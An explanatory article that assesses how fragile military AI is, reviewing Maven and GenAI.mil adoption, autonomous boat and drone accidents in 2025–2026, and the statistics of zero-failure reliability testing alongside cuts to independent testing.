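# How fragile military AI is: failure modes, the evidence for them, and the claim that collapse is near

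## What military AI is and what it means to call it fragile

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise objects, steer vehicles, sort intelligence and recommend actions. Much of its behaviour is learned from data rather than written as rules by programmers. Armed forces in the United States, Israel, Ukraine and Germany already use such software. Critics call it fragile, and some of them also expect it to collapse, which is a separate claim. A system's average record doesn't show how fragile it is, because a system that often breaks down may not be fragile in any meaningful sense, and a very fragile one can perform excellently on average.

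### Three kinds of system

A recognition model takes in sensor data, usually images, and outputs labels such as "tank" or "truck". The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace has built one into its Cheongeom anti-tank missile, where it can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without the operator's help. The firm advertises a training set of more than 800,000 image frames. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, that this many frames would make less than ten hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair because frames chosen for variety hold more information than consecutive frames of film, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the developers probably chose carefully. But a gunner would need to know which seasons, landscapes and vehicles the frames cover, and the number of frames doesn't show that.

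Autonomy software turns a goal and a stream of sensor readings into movement. The German firm Helsing tested its Centaur program on a Saab Gripen E fighter. With a human on board supervising, Centaur had full control of the flight and of the air combat against a second Gripen flown by a pilot. Helsing trained Centaur with reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a simulated task and shifts towards the moves that score well. The company claims that 24 hours of training gives Centaur decades of virtual combat experience. More of that experience carries over to real flight when the simulator resembles it more closely.

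Decision support systems analyse data and recommend actions to the people who formally make the decisions. They date from the 1970s, when engineers built them by hand as elaborate decision trees. Newer ones often include a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, which is trained on text and generates text. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which its present leaders call the Department of War). Maven contains recognition models as well as language models, so the three kinds overlap in practice.

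### How Maven gets from a sensor to a target

Project Maven began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Google, the first partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir then built the current platform. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how it works, based on Palantir's public demonstrations.

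Maven first draws in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Vision models trained on millions of labelled images then search the pictures for military objects and classify them. On the user's screen, a yellow box marks a potential target, and a blue outline marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon platform and munition for each target. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a profile of the Pentagon's chief AI officer, explains that the user weighs the options and follows the outcome without leaving the system.

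Different kinds of error can enter at any of these steps. A yellow box around a bus is a recognition error, while a missing blue outline around a hospital is more likely due to an error in a database.

Speed is the main selling point. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directs the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. An Army corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. The two figures come from different settings, but if 20 people handled 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Neither figure measures how often the yellow boxes are right.

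Maven also handles text. During Operation Epic Fury, the American war against Iran in 2026, specialists at US Transportation Command built about 33 small applications on it in two weeks, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One of them summarised diplomatic cables about access to bases and airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to give the commander a digest of the past 24 hours, which had previously taken four or five people hours to prepare. About half of the applications are still in use.

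### How far use has spread

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI strategy that included programmes for intelligence work, operational planning and office functions, and wider access to generative AI. "We will unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers", he said, as quoted in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. Two months later his deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a protected line in the multi-year defence budget. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active Maven users that spring. By September a Pentagon official put the number at more than 100,000 personnel, according to Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands.

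Far more people use GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the department's soldiers, civilians and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, which is allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information. The portal later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

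GenAI.mil had 80,000 users at its launch and a million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million personnel were using it, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same number as daily users, which can hardly be right. The Department of War reported that just over 1.6 million people had used the portal at all in its first six months, so more than nine in ten of them would have had to come back every day. The latest figure, from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), is about two thirds of the workforce, if both counts cover the same people. None of these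 numbers separates minor uses, such as shortening an email, from serious ones, such as finding out what a foreign ship is carrying.

Oversight has grown more slowly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete in April. The empty posts make it less likely that somebody notices a malfunction.

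### Reliability, brittleness and collapse

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions, written R(t) = P(T > t | C), where T is the time until the first failure and C stands for the conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that such a number means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it applies to, and documented evidence. A high average benchmark score shows what a system can do, but not how dependably it does it. When developers change the model, they have to retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence no longer covers it. This is demanding in wartime, when updates may be frequent. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how developers of Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, push updates to units in the field within days.

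Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when conditions differ from those it was built and tested for. In machine learning, the cause is often distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a vision model trained mostly on desert terrain that then has to work in jungle.

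Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance after a modest change in conditions, often without warning to the user. Browne and Bailey point out that the Pentagon's usual nine-step scale, Technology Readiness Levels, can fail to detect it. A prototype may pass level 7, a demonstration in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale was made for mechanical parts, which mostly fail in ways that engineers can predict and repeat.

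Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually and visibly, so that users can adapt or fall back on something else. Collapse is a sudden, widespread loss of function from which a system or force does not recover in time to matter. People use "collapse" more loosely in public debate, but events could confirm or refute a claim of collapse in this narrower sense.

An invented example helps to keep these apart. Suppose that an army can buy one of three reconnaissance drones.

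Drone A fails on 5% of its flights, whatever the weather. Its reliability over one flight is 0.95, and its chance of completing ten flights in a row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That is poor reliability, but drone A is perfectly robust because conditions don't affect its failure rate. Its owner can plan around the losses, for example by sending two drones. If their failures are independent, both will fail only once in 400 attempts.

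Drone B fails every time it snows and never otherwise. If snow falls on 5% of days, it fails on 5% of its flights over the year, like drone A. An army that launches 100 of drone A each morning loses about five on a typical day. If it launches 100 of drone B instead, it loses all of them on days when it snows and none on other days. Sending a second drone B as a spare doesn't help, because it fails in the same snow.

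A summer trial would also rank the two drones wrongly. After 59 flights without a failure, a tester could state with 95% confidence that drone B fails on fewer than 5% of flights, but that result would apply only to clear weather and not to January snow. An enemy who learns that drone B fails in snow can choose to attack when it is snowing.

Drone C slows down in snow and alerts its operator. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how the army defined failure. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when an AI system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the matter to a human. That principle seems right for a drone that photographs bridges. For one that has four minutes to cross a defended river, slowing down may be as bad as crashing. The alert is also useless if the operator has no radio link, no time or no other aircraft to send. Graceful degradation therefore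 depends on the machine, crew and fallback together, so a laboratory cannot certify it from the software alone.

Drone B's brittleness would cause a collapse only if the army had no other drones, had scrapped its older aircraft, and was attacked in a week when it snowed. If the army still had many older aircraft, it could use them instead, and the failure would be a brief setback. So to conclude that a military with brittle AI is about to collapse, we also need to know how many units share the weakness, what the force can fall back on, and how quickly it can do so.

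### Why one verdict on "military AI" misleads

Wood and colleagues sort military AI into eleven uses, from nominating targets to searching policy documents, and argue that a criticism of one use often doesn't apply to another. Face recognition, which the company Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, risks false matches and bias by appearance. A program by the firm Primer that transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech may instead misread a harmless local idiom as a threat. Software that predicts when aircraft need maintenance has the least data on the failures that matter most, because the worst accidents destroy the aircraft and often the data with it.

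The same holds within a single technology. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon search tool, uses a language model mainly to find existing policy documents. A tool that only retrieves documents is much less likely to make up a regulation than a chatbot that drafts new text. Evidence that chatbots invent facts is therefore weak evidence against GAMECHANGER and no evidence against the guidance system of an anti-tank missile.

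This argument has a limit. Wood and colleagues' own summary table lists reliability or robustness among the technical challenges in all eleven rows, so a general worry about fragile machine learning has some basis. But a single score for fragility would not work, because what counts as a failure, and which conditions cause it, differ from row to row. Wood and colleagues also accept that lawmakers may need the umbrella term to define what a rule covers.

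As a remedy, they propose a template for policy writing that names the type of system, its capability, the step in the work where people use it, and the control those people keep over it. "Military AI is fragile" then has to become a testable claim, such as "image classifiers that nominate vehicles as targets, with an analyst approving each one, lose accuracy in snow".

### How far to trust the evidence

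Evidence about these systems varies widely in quality. The ranking below covers only evidence of how systems perform in the field. It is based on how much access each source had to the system's records and how much the source gains from being believed.

| Rank | Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official investigation or audit | Causes, from records and interviews | Narrow remit; may come from the institution at fault |
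| 2 | Test report | Failure rates under stated conditions | Trials are gentler than combat |
| 3 | Leaked document | What an organisation knew or decided | The rest of the file stays hidden |
| 4 | Anonymous sources | That something happened, and roughly how | Outsiders cannot check details |
| 5 | Developers' claims | What a product does at its best | The claimant has something to sell |
| 6 | Laboratory experiment | That a mechanism of failure is real | The set-up differs from the fielded system |
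| 7 | Invented scenario | That a failure is conceivable | Silent on how often it happens |

Laboratory work ranks low only because of the question being asked. A careful experiment is better than most of the evidence ranked above it at settling whether a particular trick can fool a classifier at all. The order of ranks 4 and 5 is also debatable, since an anonymous source may have a grudge.

An example that Kreps recounts shows why investigations should come first. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. To outsiders, the same event could have looked like a machine failure. It is seldom possible to tell operator error from machine failure from early news coverage, which is a reason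 for caution about cases such as the missile strike on a school in Minab that Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, sets beside the debate on AI targeting.

Test results should be read alongside the conditions of the test. Allied forces tried out AI decision support in the 2025 exercise Talisman Sabre, and Kreps warns that results from such exercises may overstate readiness if nobody in them behaves like a determined enemy. Feinberg's memo, which became public through Reuters, has a different limit, because it proves a decision about funding but nothing about performance.

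A surprising amount of the evidence is anonymous testimony. Outsiders know about Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people as possible targets, mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The story that a chatbot's false report nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship comes from unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, and TechRadar notes that the Pentagon did not comment.

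Developers make many claims about their systems, most of them favourable. Intrafind, which sells the German armed forces a document assistant called iFinder, claims that its chatbot cannot hallucinate (present a false statement as fact) because it works from validated data. Wood and colleagues answer that a language model produces likely continuations of text, so validated data may lower the risk but cannot remove it. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a US Army captain says that an agent his team built cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. He may well be right, but he gives no error rate for the agent's work.

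Nearly all of the public record has that gap. Calculating a failure rate requires counts of both failures and uses, and published accounts rarely give both. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident stories to classify causes but decline to compute rates from them. According to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, US officials claim that Maven helped to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours, but that figure comes without a count of mistakes. In the case of the Chinese ship, we have one mistake but don't know how many other reports were sound.

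Secrecy hides both failures and successes. Wood and colleagues say that parts of their survey are educated guesswork, and the Transportation Command official who praised the wartime applications said that many details of other tools are classified. Failures tend to become public when they kill people or alarm an insider enough to talk, and successes when an official wants to advertise them. Near misses and months in which everything worked go unreported, so a reader who counts headlines will misjudge the systems without being able to tell in which direction.

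Opening the archives would only partly help. Kreps observes that AI-assisted targeting often lacks reliable logs of the inputs and model version behind a recommendation, and she wants the services to attach such a record to every recommendation. Without one, even commanders with full clearance cannot work out afterwards why a strike occurred.

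## How often autonomous boats and drones break down

Breakdowns are easier to recognise in autonomous boats and drones than in most other military AI. A drifting boat or a crashed drone has clearly failed, and bystanders can film it, whereas a bad targeting recommendation may leave no visible trace. Even so, the public record contains only a few accidents, most of them in American trials in 2025, and some successes, many of which the manufacturers announced.

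### Three accidents at sea

In May 2025 the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats in an exercise when boats began to reject commands and idle in the water. Personnel towed boats to shore through the night and until nine the next morning. The boats ran Lattice, a program from the American defence company Anduril that coordinates uncrewed machines and sends them orders. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the episode that November, and a critical blog post, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reprints the main passage.

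Accounts differ on how many boats stopped. The Navy was trying to launch 30. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same Journal report, reports that more than a dozen idled. Anduril, in a reply quoted at length in Martin Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, says "several" boats needed a tow because of a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed.

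Four sailors wrote in a routine follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force" unless somebody corrected and vetted the software configuration at once. The Navy maintains that it handled the exercise safely. The sailors' version deserves some weight because they were writing for their own service, not for the press. These accounts contain no evidence that an AI model misjudged its surroundings. In this exercise, idling left boats adrift where they could endanger other vessels, though it may still be a sensible default for a boat that cannot use its commands, since a stopped boat does less damage than a runaway one.

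In the next accident, on 23 June, an uncrewed boat flipped a support boat in a California harbour. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported it. A Navy spokesperson blamed "an inadvertent command" that started the uncrewed boat's engine while it was under tow, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical malfunction had sent the command.

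The fullest account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). The boat was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot vessel built by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock against autonomous mode. In that mode the GARC had to stay 80 metres from all other objects, but it was tied to a towboat. The GARC sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. It then turned back towards the overturned boat, and it is still unclear why. A second captain steered his vessel into the GARC's path while a third towboat picked up the man in the water, who was not seriously injured. The incident lasted three minutes.

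The safety investigation traced the accident to the operator's mistake. That is partly right, but one mistaken message should not be able to start a boat, and the towboat captain had no way to stop it. The engineers seem to have agreed, because they added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their operating mode prominently. The software's spacing rule may have worked as its programmers intended, but in a situation they had not planned for.

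In July, during another Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials were working on the software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and published the story in August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) uses the footage to identify the stalled boat as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as a GARC.

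One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and the July accidents combined software failures with human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. This means that programs on the same boat failed to exchange data properly, which is different from losing a radio link. The July collision is the most likely case of an AI error in the record, because a boat steering itself should avoid a stationary object in daylight. But it is unclear from published accounts whether the GARC was steering itself at the time. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract of nearly $20 million with L3Harris, according to two of Reuters' sources. The Pentagon did not explain the pause, but it suggests some concern about the software.

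### Anduril's aircraft in trials and in Ukraine

Anduril's small aircraft have failed in trials and in combat. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force summary of tests in November 2025 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. In one test, a military plane released an Altius, a winged drone for surveillance and strikes, which nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Reuters gives no cause for either crash.

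Ghost X, a drone that looks like a miniature helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in January 2025 during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany. Anduril attributes the crash to a rotor problem that it has since fixed. An Army spokesman said the drone performed well in cold, in heat and at high altitude, but needed better power management in extreme cold. The Daily Upside reports that in August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged the engine of an uncrewed Anduril fighter before a planned flight, and that an interceptor drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

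Anduril's record in Ukraine is more serious. The company sent about 40 of the original Ghost model early in the war, and they performed poorly against Russian electronic warfare, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans. About 100 Altius drones followed in 2023. Ukrainian forces stopped using Altius in 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal.

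If so, the decision did not permanently bind all of Ukraine's armed forces. Britain announced a £30 million contract for more Altius drones in March 2025, and its defence ministry later told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy had received them and was satisfied. The ministry arranged the deal, so it isn't a neutral judge. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, claims that Altius has destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Ukrainian armed forces treat the effectiveness of their weapons as secret and would not comment. Anduril concedes that Altius and Ghost struggled early in the conflict, when heavy electronic warfare left many drones, including other companies' models, with effective hit rates of 10 to 15%.

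Another American product from the same war zone, an AEGIR-W drone boat made by the Sierra Nevada Corporation, washed up on a Turkish beach with a live warhead on 20 March 2026 (Yaylali 2026). The Turkish navy towed it out to sea and blew it up. It was the fifth stray naval drone to reach Turkish shores since September 2025. The earlier ones were Ukrainian boats of the Magura family. A lost radio link, engine trouble or battle damage could each explain the grounding.

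The table sorts the main cases by their most likely cause.

| Date | System | Setting | Cause on the best public account | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Ghost | Combat in Ukraine | Jamming; poor grasp of local conditions | Loss of navigation and human error |
| 2023–2024 | Altius | Combat in Ukraine | Electronic warfare, according to Anduril | Probably loss of navigation or communications |
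| January 2025 | Ghost X | Army exercise | Rotor problem, according to Anduril | Mechanical |
| May 2025 | Boats with Lattice | Navy exercise | Software configuration | Software |
| June 2025 | GARC | Tow before a trial | Operator's mistaken command; no override | Human error and design |
| July 2025 | Corsair and GARC | Navy trial | Software glitch and human error | Mixed; AI error possible |
| November 2025 | Two Altius | Air Force trials | Unknown | Unknown |
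| March 2026 | AEGIR-W | Black Sea | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the incidents in the table is a confirmed case of an AI model misreading a scene and making a bad choice. The known causes are mostly older machinery problems, such as a bad rotor, a wrong setting, two programs that don't exchange data properly, or a jammed signal. The remedy depends on the cause, since more training data would not fix a rotor. The cause matters less to a commander who needs the boat immediately, and the previous section's definition of reliability counts failures from any cause.

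### Are failures in trials a good sign?

Anduril answered the press reports in a blog post, admitting that "we do fail … a lot". The company said that more than 200 engineers at six sites carry out thousands of tests a year, that the reported setbacks are a tiny fraction of them, and that tests are meant to find faults. It gave the example of an Altius demonstration, which it paused because a software fault made the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed the fault and the drone flew two days later. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established competitors were to blame for the bad press. Albergotti largely takes the company's side and thinks that if failed tests are the worst thing critics can find, Anduril is doing very well.

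The principle is sound, because a trial that nothing can fail teaches very little. Anduril posted video of a new hovering drone crashing in November 2025, and a company that hid its crashes would be more worrying. Most of the documented failures also happened in trials or exercises. The only exceptions in the table are the two early Ukrainian cases and the stray AEGIR-W, which isn't Anduril's.

But the order of events weakens the defence. Altius crashed at Eglin about two years after Anduril had shipped it to a war and described it as battle-ready, and people expect fewer crashes from a finished weapon than from a prototype. This objection is much weaker if the crews at Eglin were trying out a new version. Earlier trials of the first Ghost had not prepared it for Russian jamming, so Ukrainian soldiers discovered the weakness at risk to themselves. Anduril then redesigned the drone using Ukrainian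 feedback and delivered Ghost X to the front in December 2023.

The sailors who complained in May 2025 objected to being misguided as well as to the boats stopping. This matters because learning from failure only works if the customer hears about the failures. Schimpf suspects his competitors, and one may well have tipped off a reporter, but that does little to answer the complaint, because no rival wrote the sailors' comments or the Air Force test summary.

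If the fail-and-fix method works, each version of a drone should fail less often than the last. Anduril could show this, but the figures in its reply are mostly hours flown. The reply also approvingly quotes the view that an 85% solution today is far better than a perfect one that comes too late. Taken literally, an 85% solution fails on 15 missions out of 100. That rate would be excellent for a cheap attack drone, given the hit rates in Ukraine, but poor for a boat that has to pick up two pilots from the sea.

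### The successful runs

In June 2026 a Corsair sea drone recovered the two-man crew of an American Apache helicopter that had crashed off Oman, and took them to a spot where another helicopter could hoist them up. On 12 July three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility for submarines and ships in the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026) reports that this was the first American use of sea drones in combat. Five days later, in a naval exercise near Hawaii, a GARC drone boat with an explosive warhead blew a large hole in a decommissioned warship. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that the warhead functioned as designed.

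These events mark progress since the accidents. In the summer of 2025, Manson writes, the people behind Replicator, the Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones, were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. Both boat models that apparently collided in July 2025 carried explosives to a target a year later. The Navy also kept buying boats, and gave Saronic a $392 million production contract for the Corsair in December 2025, according to Anadolu's *US sea drones enter combat*.

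AI's contribution is less clear. A Corsair can operate autonomously or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026), so a hit on a dock does not prove that software steered the boat there. The announcement also counts the boats that hit the port but not those launched, so we can't calculate a success rate from the three hits.

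Larger vessels have made longer trips. The Seahawk, a 145-ton uncrewed ship from the defence contractor Leidos, sailed with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt in the autumn of 2026. No uncrewed ship of its size had deployed with a carrier group before, according to Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026). Leidos says that the Seahawk's sister ship, the Sea Hunter, travelled autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, more than 2,000 nautical miles. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, was still cautious that October. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* quotes him on the difference between the land war in Ukraine and crossing 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

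Most of the remaining evidence comes from company demonstrations. In January 2026 Saronic ran eight of its Corsair boats day and night for about a week, more than 70 nautical miles offshore. The company paid for the test and supplied the results, which MarineLink published in *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026). It says the boats covered over 4,500 nautical miles, made more than 30 autonomous harbour transits and kept going in waves of over five feet, and that one boat held its position for five days. Saronic says it found things to improve in the hardware and software, but it doesn't say how often a boat stopped or an operator had to step in.

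In October 2026 Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai demonstrated a 368-ton autonomous vessel to the US Navy off Long Beach, California. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* relies on the companies' statement. The trial lasted about three and a half hours and combined HD Hyundai's navigation system with Anduril's Lattice software. It included emergency responses to system failures, which are more useful to rehearse than a smooth voyage, but it was still a short, planned event with the customers watching.

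### Why a list of accidents gives no failure rate

Two public databases have filed the American boat accidents as AI incidents. *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes both the collision and the capsizing to software glitches. This is misleading about the capsizing, which the investigators traced to an operator's mistake. The AI Incident Database's entry on the capsizing relies on a single news report.

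Such lists show what can go wrong but not how often, because they leave out the number of missions. The GARC was involved in two known accidents in June and July 2025. If GARCs went out 50 times in those months, the accident rate was 4%, and if they went out 5,000 times, it was 0.04%. Either rate is possible, since BlackSea had delivered more than 100 of the boats by August. A growing fleet could also have more accidents each year even as each boat became safer.

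The count of failures is unreliable as well. The public learned of the July collision only because somebody gave Reuters a video.

Manufacturers tend to publish how much their systems operate but not how often they fail. Anduril told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results, and Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed. Leidos claims more than 200,000 nautical miles and 14,000 hours of "safe" autonomous operation in ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026). "Safe" operation could still include breakdowns, because a ship could be disabled in open water for six hours without harming anyone.

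Ghost X comes closest to having public figures for both failures and total use. Anduril reports that one Army brigade flew it for more than 200 hours on nearly 400 sorties. If the crash at Hohenfels was the only failure in 400 sorties, the failure rate was 0.25%, and we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1.2%. That would be a respectable record for a small helicopter drone. Ten more unfilmed failures would raise the rate to 2.75%. The Army presumably knows how many failures there were.

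### How many flawless trials it takes

If a boat has completed every one of its trials, engineers can estimate its minimum reliability with a short calculation called a zero-failure test.

Let R be the probability that the boat completes one mission. If the trials are independent, the probability that it completes n of them in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A mediocre boat can also have a lucky streak, so the tester chooses n large enough to make such luck improbable. With a confidence level C of 95%, a boat whose reliability is only R should have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

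Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it turns the inequality around:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For C = 0.95, the numerator is about −3.00. Dividing it by ln(0.9), about −0.105, gives 28.4, so demonstrating 90% reliability takes 29 trials without a failure. Demonstrating 99% takes 299 trials, and 99.9% takes 2,995. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, so each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many trials.

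If one failure is allowed, demonstrating 90% reliability takes 46 trials instead of 29, and demonstrating 99% takes 473 instead of 299. Testing soon becomes prohibitively expensive for weapons that destroy themselves. Reuters puts the price of a Ukrainian sea drone at close to $250,000, so 299 full attack runs would use up about $75 million worth of boats, and 2,995 would use up about $750 million worth. American boats can cost several times as much.

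The same formula can be solved for reliability. A system that completes n trials without a failure has demonstrated a reliability of at least (1 − C)^(1/n) at confidence level C. The next table applies this to the successful runs, on the generous assumption that nothing went wrong in any of them.

| Record | Counted as | Reliability it would demonstrate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai and Anduril demonstration | 1 mission of 3.5 hours | 5% |
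| Corsair strike on Bandar Abbas | 3 attack missions | 37% |
| Saronic's January test | 8 missions of a week | 69% |
| Leidos's 14,000 hours | 19 missions of a month | 85% |
| Saronic's harbour transits | 30 transits | 90% |

These percentages are lower bounds on reliability, and the boats may be far better. The demonstration off Long Beach could have come from a vessel that almost never fails, or from one that fails nine times out of ten and happened to succeed that day. The Leidos figure is the most surprising, because 14,000 hours amounts to only about 19 voyages of 30 days, and the Navy wants ships of this kind to stay out for months.

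### Why updates reset the count

The formula holds only if failure is clearly defined and the trials resemble the missions, conditions that real trials seldom meet. Saronic tested in moderate to rough seas with simulated losses of communication, so its results are a poor guide to performance in a storm or under types of jamming that the simulation left out.

The assumption that boats fail independently is even harder to justify. Eight boats running the same program in the same water are not really eight separate trials. In May 2025, more than a dozen boats using Lattice idled during the same exercise. If each boat had had an independent 10% chance of stopping, the probability of 12 particular boats all stopping would have been one in a trillion. A shared software fault is a much better explanation, and adding more boats to a trial provides little extra evidence about such a fault.

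Testers must also count every trial from the start. If they restart the count after each failure and report the best streak, even a bad system will pass eventually. A drone that fails on 15% of its flights will take about 740 flights, on average, to produce 29 successes in a row. A company that runs thousands of tests a year could record such a streak without improving the drone.

However, testers can legitimately start again after an update, because the change makes earlier evidence out of date. Engineers update software constantly, and Anduril says it pushes updates to users in real time. If a new version came out every week, a tester would need 43 flawless trials a day to demonstrate 99% reliability before the next one. Repairs are changes too, so when Altius flew two days after Anduril fixed its launch fault, the flight counted as one success for the repaired version, which demonstrates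 a reliability of 5%.

Engineers can reduce this problem. If the warning lights and the steering run on completely separate programs, changing the colour of a light shouldn't affect steering, so the earlier steering trials remain valid. Saronic saved a few dozen scenes from its January test and replays them digitally against each new version to catch old faults that have returned. But a replay of the same harbour doesn't count as a new trial, because a program that has handled a scene once will probably handle it again, and other harbours may be different.

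### What has happened to independent testing

Manufacturers choose which results to publish, so the missing numbers would have to come from testers who don't sell the product. At the Pentagon, that mainly means the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025, the same month the Lattice boats stopped, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, which makes it easier for an unreliable boat to get through testing.

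The AI strategy of January 2026 went further, with a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements that are not written into law (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The strategy also requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the one-month target. It named assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but did not assign the work to a particular office or direct any money to it.

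The 30-day target applies to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, not to a boat's navigation software. Running the tests is faster for these models, because there is no vehicle to recover after a failure, and a tester could run 2,995 queries overnight. Writing queries that resemble real military work and having competent people judge the answers is slower, and a month is a short time for it.

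Kane and Chaudhry consider many of the old barriers to rapid adoption overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They add that haste may defeat its own purpose, because operators stop using tools whose weaknesses nobody has identified. The Pentagon also missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and by mid-August it had not commented on their status.

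A defender of the new approach could reply that war reveals faults no test office would have found, as it did with Ghost in Ukraine. That is a good argument for fielding cheap drones early, provided somebody records the missions as well as the crashes, but a weaker one for expensive ships. Testing still has some funding. The 2025 budget law set aside $174 million for an autonomy test centre and $3.6 billion, about 20 times as much, for buying small and medium uncrewed vessels.

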